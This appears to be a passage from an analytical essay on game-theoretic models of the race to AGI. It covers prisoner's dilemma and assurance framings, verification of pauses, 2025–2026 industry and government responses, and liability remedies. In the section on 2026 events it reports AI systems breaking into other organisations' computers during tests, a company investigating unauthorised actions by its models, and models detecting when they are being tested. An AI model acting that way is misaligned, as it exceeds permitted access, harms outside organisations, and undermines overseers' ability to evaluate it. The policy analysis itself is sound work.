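*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk, without knowing what the other will choose. The country that finishes first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

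A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left side, the race is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose that finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth nothing, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one. A country that accelerates alone then gains 3 on average, before subtracting c. If c is 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 3 instead of the 5 they would have had by staying cautious. If c is 4, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other stays cautious. But if one accelerates, the other still gains 3 by matching it, because it loses c either way.

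In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with probability a, and until then both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Joint caution is stable if:

a × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − a) × (careful return − fast return)

The careful return is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and the fast return is what it earns per round by accelerating alone. Suppose c is 2, so the square brackets contain 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the careful return needs to exceed the fast return by only about 0.11. If the chance is 50%, it needs to exceed it by 1. An agreement that held while AGI was far off could therefore break down as AGI came closer. The agreement might not hold even early on, because companies with more advanced AI often earn more from it, which would make the fast return larger than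 the careful return.

### Choosing whether to build at all

The cautious countries in the RAND model still get AGI eventually. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, considers two sides that can also decide not to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that wins and keeps control of its AI gets W, and the loser gets a negative payoff L. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both sides get D, which is far below zero. The essay assumes the winner's AI can defeat any later one or prevent its creation, so only the winner's AI matters.

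Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|. This is less than the 0 that a side gets if nobody builds, which makes the game an assurance game, when:

p > W / (W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that fear of disaster could restrain a country only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. By this formula, the threshold is that high only if losing control would be no worse than winning would be good.

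An invented example, which adds a cost of building, shows how the game changes. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each side loses 200 in a disaster, and building costs 1. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| What happens | A's payoff if the chance of disaster is 2% | A's payoff if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
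| Only A builds | 4.8 | −12 |
| Both build | −0.1 | −16.5 |
| Only B builds | −4 | −20 |

At a 2% chance of disaster, each actor does better by building, whatever the other does. Both then get −0.1 when they could have had 0 by holding back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, A loses 12 by building alone, so it would rather hold back if B does too. But if B builds, A gets −16.5 by building and −20 by holding back, so this is an assurance game. The change from one game to the other happens at a 9/210 chance of disaster, or about 4.3%.

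Below about 2% in this example, both sides would rather race each other than have nobody build. They then face no dilemma, even though everyone outside the race bears the same risk without a chance at the prize. In an assurance game between two builders, mutual restraint is in the builders' own interest, but it may become best for the world at a much lower level of risk.

The essay replies to several writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with Trammell on the model of growth and existential risk. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful", because countries would be too tempted to break out and seize a decisive lead. He added that climate treaties had fared badly even though climate seemed a much easier problem. But a country that leaves a climate treaty saves money and still benefits from most of the other countries' emissions cuts. In the example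 with a 10% chance of disaster, by contrast, a country that breaks out alone expects to lose 12. It would do so only if it thought its rival was about to build, or that the danger was much smaller.

### Expecting the rival to build

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries are racing to deploy an AGI worth V, and the longer they spend on safety research, the likelier it is that the system will be safe. After τ years this chance is:

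π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The number λ measures how quickly safety research succeeds. If it is 0.2, five years of research give a 63% chance of safety and ten years give 86%. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D, here a positive number. Their expected payoffs are:

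- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country wants to lead if leading pays more than following. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels. What remains is:

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when countries deploy. With the figures from the invented example and a 10% chance of disaster, a country wants to lead whenever the prize is worth more than about 1.1. If it compared deploying only with its present situation, it would require a prize of at least 23.3. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because a country in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

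He adds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If the loss doubled to 400, the upper limit would rise from 23.3 to 45.6, but the lower limit, which determines when countries deploy, would stay at 1.1. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the same deployments worse for countries, but doesn't lead them to deploy where they would otherwise have waited.

### Two outcomes of one game

The three models are easier to reconcile than their conclusions make them seem. In the example with a 10% chance of disaster, a country gets −12 if only it builds, −20 if only its rival does, and 0 if neither does. Tan compares the first two payoffs and leaves out the third because he assumes that somebody will deploy. An assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and a worse one in which both race. On this reading, Tan's result describes the worse one.

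Tan himself comes close to this reading. He writes that the RAND study covers the period before a race begins, while in his model the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He also accepts that a leader would weigh the catastrophe again if it could verify that its rival was years from deploying. In the RAND model, too, c cancels out when a country's rival accelerates, because the country suffers the loss c whatever it does.

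If a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, going first adds nothing to the risk, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision to go first. It does matter if the rival might hold back, because going first then adds to the risk.

Suppose building gains a country g if its rival also builds and loses it h if the rival does not. The country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above g/(g + h). At a 10% chance of disaster, g is 3.5 and h is 12, so the country needs to be only about 23% confident that its rival will hold back.

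| Chance of disaster | Loss to each side | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 71% |
| 10% | 200 | 23% |
| 20% | 200 | 8% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2% |

A worse catastrophe can't restrain a country that is certain its rival will build. But it greatly reduces how much a less certain country needs to trust its rival before it will hold back.

Fear of defeat has the opposite effect, making the good outcome harder to reach. The essay correctly points out that the threshold W/(W + |D|) does not contain L, so this fear never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does increase the trust a country needs before it will hold back. If the country valued defeat by a rival's AI at −100 instead of 0, it would need to be 80% confident, not 23%, that its rival would hold back too. Aschenbrenner's pessimism makes more sense as a claim about trust than as a claim about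 which game the countries are playing.

### Players who think they are safer than their rivals

The size of the catastrophe does affect the race if a player believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. For a race in which the winner takes everything, Tan gives the advantage of leading over following as:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Here π_self and π_rival are the player's estimates of the chance that each system is safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium" because it measures how much the player values saving the world from its rival's carelessness.

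Suppose a company thinks its own system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 12% chance. If the loss from a disaster is 200, the premium on deploying first is 8 (4% of 200), almost as much as the 8.2 the company expects from the prize after paying the cost of building. The company would therefore want to deploy before its rival even if it didn't care about the prize. If the loss were 2,000, the premium would be 80. So the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to win the race, if they think their own system is safer.

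This company would still prefer that nobody built, because building alone would leave it 7.8 worse off. But it will hold back only if it is at least 49% confident that its rival will too, compared with 23% when both sides put the risk at 10%. A loss ten times as large lowers the 49% threshold only to 22%, and no loss, however large, lowers it below 20%. A larger shared loss therefore does much less to stop a race between rivals who distrust each other's competence.

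Tan uses the same reasoning to argue that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would not by itself slow the race. An accident could do more than he allows if neither side is certain to build. If it convinced both countries that the chance of disaster was 10% instead of 2%, the prisoner's dilemma in the example would become an assurance game. But both countries would have to draw the same lesson, and a company that blamed the accident on a rival's poor safety work might speed up.

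### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons seem to contradict Tan, since the prospect of mutual destruction is widely thought to have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. He explains the difference by what happens to a country that waits. In a nuclear standoff it survives and gets 0, so it strikes first only if the prize is greater than:

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

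Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. The threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious. In an AI race, a country that waits gets little or nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers the full disaster if its rival fails.

Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, there is no way to retaliate.

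In reply, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma if a country loses 1 by arming but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country that arms alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both arm, each loses 1. Using the weapons is an assurance game if each side can retaliate but a first strike would weaken the retaliation. In the essay's figures, a country loses 2 if it strikes a peaceful rival, 4 if both strike, and 5 if it is struck while holding back. The essay likens the AI race to this second game, with loss of control of the AI as the penalty for going first.

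Tan's contrast also depends on assuming that a nuclear rival will stay peaceful if a country waits, while an AI rival will deploy. By the essay's figures, a country certain of a nuclear attack would also do better to strike, losing 4 instead of 5. Deterrence worked during the Cold War partly because neither government became certain that an attack was coming.

The nuclear case still differs, because a country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after an attack and so doesn't need to act on mere suspicion. According to the essay, if the power to retaliate were perfectly secure, holding back would be best whatever the other side did. A country that fears losing an AI race has no such protection, and suspicion gives it a stronger reason to build. Nuclear powers could also demonstrate their ability to retaliate by testing their weapons, but nobody can demonstrate that the next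 AI system will escape its makers' control.

### What verification and trust have to supply

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their answers don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. To tell, one would need to know whether they would keep to a pause they could secretly break.

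Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask what would make coordination work. Unlike the firms in their work on pauses, the two companies in this model cannot restart development once they stop. The danger at each moment depends on the more advanced of the two systems, and it ends when both companies have stopped. A company that stops keeps its existing product but earns less from it as its rival pulls ahead.

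If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they never race beyond a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop as well. If detection is slow, the company that stops first may lose ground for a long time while the danger continues. In one version, racing for ever can be an equilibrium if the average time to detect a stop is longer than:

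(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Here λ is the rate at which disaster strikes while the race continues, α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast its rival's progress reduces that profit, and r is the company's discount rate. With λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1, the limit is 15 periods. Lowering λ to 0.6 reduces the limit to 7. Monitoring can therefore be slower when the technology is more dangerous, which agrees with the finding that greater danger makes restraint easier.

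Trust matters separately, because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Faster monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. With the first set of figures, in which the danger is extreme (a 63% chance of disaster in every period of racing), Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

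| Average time to detect a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | The companies may stop together at once or race for ever |
| 1 period | They always race for ever |
| Half a period | Racing for ever is no longer certain, and they may stop at once |

When detection takes three periods, a company that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk in the meantime, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. When detection takes one period, waiting is less risky and therefore tempting, but if both companies wait, neither stops. When detection takes half a period, a company can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

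Even then, two companies that were both willing to stop could still race for ever with a probability of up to about 90%. That upper limit would fall below 1% if each thought there was an even chance that the other was willing to stop. Inspectors can report that a company has stopped, but they can't convince its rival that it would stop if the rival did.

Verification may also fail near the end of a race. Tan expects monitoring of computing power and independent safety audits to calm a race while both countries are far from AGI. But if inspectors report that one country is about to succeed, the other may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that public knowledge of a close race raises the risk. This is a reason for the countries to agree to stop well short of deployment, when inspectors' reports are less likely to provoke either of them.

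### One winner, one estimate of the risk and two players

All these results depend on how much the loser gets. In the invented example with a 10% chance of disaster, a country whose rival is certain to build does better by letting it win if the loser receives more than about 39% of the prize. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower may benefit from the leader's work, and suggest that China may care more about using AI widely than about building the most advanced system. *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate its private benefits. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create supports this, but he studied ordinary products, and a superintelligence that gave its owner lasting military dominance would be a very different kind of prize.

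A commenter on the online essay added that a defeated side might keep much of what it values if the winner shared most of its values. This may be truer of two American companies than of the United States and China.

The models also assume that only the first system can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that each system built has its own 10% chance of causing one. Two systems then carry a 19% risk, and a country whose rival builds gets about −35 by building too and −20 by holding back. Its own system now adds risk, so the shared loss deters it even if it is certain that its rival will build. The essay's author accepts, in a reply to a comment, that restraint could then become the only equilibrium if the danger were high enough. The cancellation therefore applies better to a contest that ends with the first AGI than to a world in which several companies each release dangerous systems.

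Disagreement about the risk is harder to deal with. Suppose one country puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 10%. The optimistic country builds regardless of what its rival does. The worried country would prefer that neither built, but it knows its rival will, so it builds too and expects a payoff of −16.5. As with the unilateralist's curse, a single optimist determines the outcome. In the RAND study, cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the danger, and the study lists differing perceptions among the factors it leaves out.

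The essay claims that cooperation should be possible by the company leaders' own estimates of the risk. It notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. Altman's and Hassabis's descriptions could each fit a figure above or below the 4.3% threshold. The threshold also depends on what a leader hopes to win. If a leader thought a much longer life would be as good as an early death would be bad, the essay's formula would give a threshold of 50%, and none of these estimates is known to be that high.

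Tan argues that his result survives with more than two players, because the shared loss cancels between any pair of them. But the number of players matters a great deal for the good equilibrium, which requires all of them to hold back. If each of five rivals independently holds back with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all do is 59%. With nineteen rivals it is 14%. In the example with a 10% chance of disaster, a company would hold back if it had five rivals and build if it had nineteen. Fudenberg and Koh show that their result about stopping extends to any number of companies, because the others see when one stops, but it requires them to see this immediately.

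## What AI companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

Barnett suggested a way to test his view that developers' own stakes already make them careful. If AI companies wanted a slower pace but felt forced to keep up with one another, they would lobby for limits on everybody while moving as fast as they could. He knew of no such lobbying, which suggested to him that the companies do not want to go much slower. If he is right about their incentives, a company that sees a serious danger should slow down without waiting for its rivals, because a disaster would ruin it too, and it should have little need for a law that binds them.

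When Barnett wrote this, in the discussion of Sharpe's 2025 essay, companies' requests were consistent with his view. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised a Republican proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wanted a national rule that would make developers publish how they test their models and guard against dangers. Such a rule would not have slowed any developer much. But he added that companies might become less willing to publish these details as models grew more powerful, so the law might have to give them a reason to do so.

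### Calls for limits on everyone

Anthropic had also promised to pause development by itself if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its precautions. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its caution now depends partly on how close its rivals are, as the leading team's does in *Racing to the Precipice*.

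In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate change of pace. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

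On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same access as an employee, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law might forbid such an agreement. He proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments later, where possible. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

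Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's campaign, reports that Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg's position is the closest to what Barnett's view predicts, since he wanted each company to take its own precautions and saw no need for joint limits.

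On 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" and often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

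These are the requests that Barnett had not seen in 2025. They also go well beyond what Anthropic does alone:

| Measure | Anthropic by itself | Amodei's aim for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may help build the next | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Extra time for safety work | At least six weeks, on one model | A year or two |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes |

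The joint waiting period is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposes on itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6–12% of the extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. If a company's own stake in survival were enough motivation, the two columns should be much closer. Evaluators are the exception, probably because they take up little of a company's time.

Barnett could answer that a company risks little by asking for a law, especially when the president has already refused to slow AI down. If it expects Congress to do nothing, it can call for strict limits and be praised without having to follow them. OpenAI gave up more when it began publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It regards the figures as commercially sensitive, but rivals who can see one another's progress are better able to slow down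 together.

### What the companies did alone

Events in 2026 showed that a single AI company can pause on its own, within weeks of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reporting in July that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". OpenAI paused training on its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month after its researchers raised safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models.

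Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Amodei has claimed that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models. But in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

Barnett is right that companies sometimes slow down without a treaty or a law. Most of these pauses came after a summer in which AI systems from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A company whose systems do this faces lawsuits, new regulation and customers who no longer trust its products. A coal company whose boiler exploded would also stop work to find out why, without becoming any more concerned about the climate. Executives who had long acknowledged a risk of extinction paused training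 only when the problems had become concrete. By then, both their fear of a disaster and their ordinary business interests favoured pausing.

The delay that Anthropic announced in November is better evidence for Barnett. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company willing to give up six weeks, nearly half of a three-month lead, does not put speed above everything else.

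But part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who steals them has the model. Protecting them reduces a danger to the public and also guards the company's most valuable property. In its share prospectus in late October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and said the reason was to protect against theft. Some critics suspect that the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

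Investors did not seem to object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. The company had been listed for only 11 days, and other news may have moved the price. Still, if shareholders expect caution to win customers or avoid legal trouble, a short delay may cost the company less than its effect on the race suggests.

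The delay is also short compared with how much faster the work has become. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed but stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. Anthropic stopped much less than that, because it kept improving and releasing other models. "We called for pacing, not pausing," one of its product managers told CNBC. The company launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and its most powerful models so far on 9 November.

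Other companies had similar accidents but responded differently. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini system had broken into three companies during a test in May. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four new Gemini models, although Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had supported a slower pace. Google may have fixed the problem without needing to pause, but its releases show that when one company pauses alone, its competitors may keep releasing models.

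### Whether joint limits serve the leaders

Companies can want joint limits for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose two soft-drink makers each spend $1 billion a year on advertisements that mostly cancel each other out. Both would welcome a law that halved their advertising budgets. AI companies might likewise want to slow down together to save money, while their customers waited longer for better products. Zuckerberg's word "cartel" and Amodei's request for relief from competition law are both consistent with this possibility.

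If companies ask for joint limits, competition is probably making each of them go faster than they would all choose together. But Barnett's test does not show that the slower pace would be best for everyone else, which is the claim Barnett mainly doubts. Someone who thinks faster medical progress is worth the danger could accept all the evidence about lobbying and still oppose a slowdown.

Limits may also help leading companies keep smaller ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and then shut others out. Amodei answers such criticism by pointing to laws in California and New York whose provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden.

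A uniform slowdown favours whoever is ahead when it begins, since everyone keeps their place. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the field, and these two companies have made the most detailed proposals. Zuckerberg, whose company trails them, was the least interested. Musk's company is also behind, so his support does not fit this pattern, but agreeing in a short post required nothing of him. The employees' letter is harder to explain as a bid for advantage, because the signatories work for rival companies and cannot all expect to come out ahead.

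The kind of limit also affects which developers it burdens most. A threshold based on capability applies to the most advanced developer first, so OpenAI's proposal would bind OpenAI before it bound a start-up. A licence that required a large legal department would burden the start-up more.

Anthropic's dealings with Congress give critics a better argument than its essays do. The company shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also reports that another critic, Nathan Calvin, charged that the bill would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In November, Amodei publicly took a stricter position, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free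 to go further in most areas, and that complying with such a law should not protect companies from being sued.

Barnett's prediction has therefore failed, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which now seek common limits while continuing to compete. The strongest evidence that competition makes them less cautious is that Anthropic does less alone than Amodei wants everyone to do. A wish to burden smaller rivals would not by itself explain why he thinks his own company needs an extra year or two. Commercial advantage probably explains some details, such as which state laws the draft bill would have replaced.

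### How much effort goes into safety

Spending figures would be a better test than essays, because a company that feared for its own survival should spend heavily on safety whatever it asked of others. Such figures are scarce, and the best public evidence is about staff. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that a year later the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects.

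These people came from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable, so moving them helps safety both by adding to safety research and by taking some effort away from the race. The company also gives up more than it would by hiring new safety researchers, because it loses work that would have improved its products.

A hundred engineers are a small expense compared with the company's other commitments, however. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million. Calvin's list of complaints includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Even spread over ten years, that would be $50 billion a year, or 500 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since much of the computing power serves customers and safety researchers use some of it. Still, the gap suggests that a transfer of staff reveals little about a company's overall priorities.

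Written safety policies have spread faster than measurable safety effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, and Anthropic's policy change in February shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Bengio and colleagues also find that testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested. A company may therefore have to spend more on testing each year to learn as much as it did before.

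Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have told them this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a company keeps part of the benefit of being careful, which gives it a selfish reason to do more for safety.

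OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same day Anthropic did. This is a good example of a race to the top, because nobody forced Altman to match Anthropic's promise. But a race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see and that do not make a company fall behind its rivals. Other companies copied the promise much more readily than they copied Anthropic's delays.

The access that companies give outside evaluators is also evidence about which game they are playing. In an assurance game, a company that wants everyone to hold back has reason to let others check its work, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would prefer to keep enough secret to cheat. Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff, but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither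 Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, and attributes this partly to the need to protect intellectual property. These restrictions make it harder for rivals to be sure that a company won't cheat, but they do not prove that either company intends to, since an honest company also has trade secrets.

### What governments did

Shulman had more hope in governments, because they can stop their own companies. The United States used some of that power before the employees' letter appeared. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials judged it similarly capable to Anthropic's models. National self-interest explains this well, because export controls keep a dangerous capability out of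 foreign hands without necessarily slowing work on the next model at home.

President Trump rejected a general slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September. According to the Associated Press, he signed an AI safety accord with six technology companies on 29 September and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei welcomed it as similar to his own proposal for evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it faces no legal penalty, and it does not require any company to slow down.

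Other American politicians wanted more. In early September the sponsors of state laws on advanced AI called the summer's accidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

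In Tan's model of preemption, a warning shot does not by itself slow a race. The accidents of 2026 had somewhat more effect than that. They slowed individual companies for a few weeks and strengthened the case for common limits inside the industry, but they did not change the American president's position. Bengio and colleagues point out that a government that acts before the evidence is clear may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Trump gave a different reason for his position, speaking instead of winning.

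The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's September proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. From China's point of view, an agreement on those terms would slow both countries and leave the United States ahead, so China has less reason to accept it than the United States has to offer it.

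How long American companies could wait also depends on how far behind China is. By Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months, they could wait six weeks but not two years. The gap may be smaller by some measures. On one index, a Chinese model published in November scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. Nearly every month this year, Chinese companies have released new flagship models that anyone can download, and a law passed by Congress would not bind these companies.

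The two governments took one joint step in September, when they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about advanced AI. If an AI system escaped its makers' control and attacked computers in the other country, a call could stop that country from mistaking the accident for an act of war. The hotline does not let either government check whether the other has slowed down. Checking this would require inspectors or some way of monitoring data centres from outside, and both governments would have to consent to it.

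## Ways to make the actor bear the loss

A remedy for private gain and shared loss has to make at least one premise of the argument false. Courts and tariffs can make an actor pay for harm to others, which is impossible under premise 4. An industry whose members would all suffer from one member's accident may discipline careless members without government action. Requiring the winner of a race to share the prize weakens premise 1, because the winner keeps less of the gain.

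### A company cannot pay more than it is worth

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would count the whole loss when deciding how careful to be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why this fails for large losses. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court awards the victims $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger award gives that person no more reason to be careful.

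Suppose care costs x, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm L. The best level of care for everyone together minimises x + p(x)L. A company whose assets, A, are smaller than L has only A to lose, so if it is liable for any harm it causes, it minimises:

x + p(x)A

An actor worth A that causes a loss of L bears at most A/L of that loss. A company worth $100 billion that could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe would bear no more than 1%. Suppose it could spend $1 billion to lower the chance of that catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%. This would reduce the world's expected loss by $10 billion but the company's by at most $100 million, so the company would not spend the money.

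The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the liability, while skipping it leaves a 2% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The company therefore buys the precaution. For this reason, Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence.

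But a negligence rule works only if courts know what reasonable care is. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence would require AI companies only to follow established safety practices, even though nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Strict liability would also reward a company for finding better practices. Neither rule helps with extinction, because no court would be left to hear the case.

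With insurance, a company can pay larger claims, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments therefore often require such insurance.

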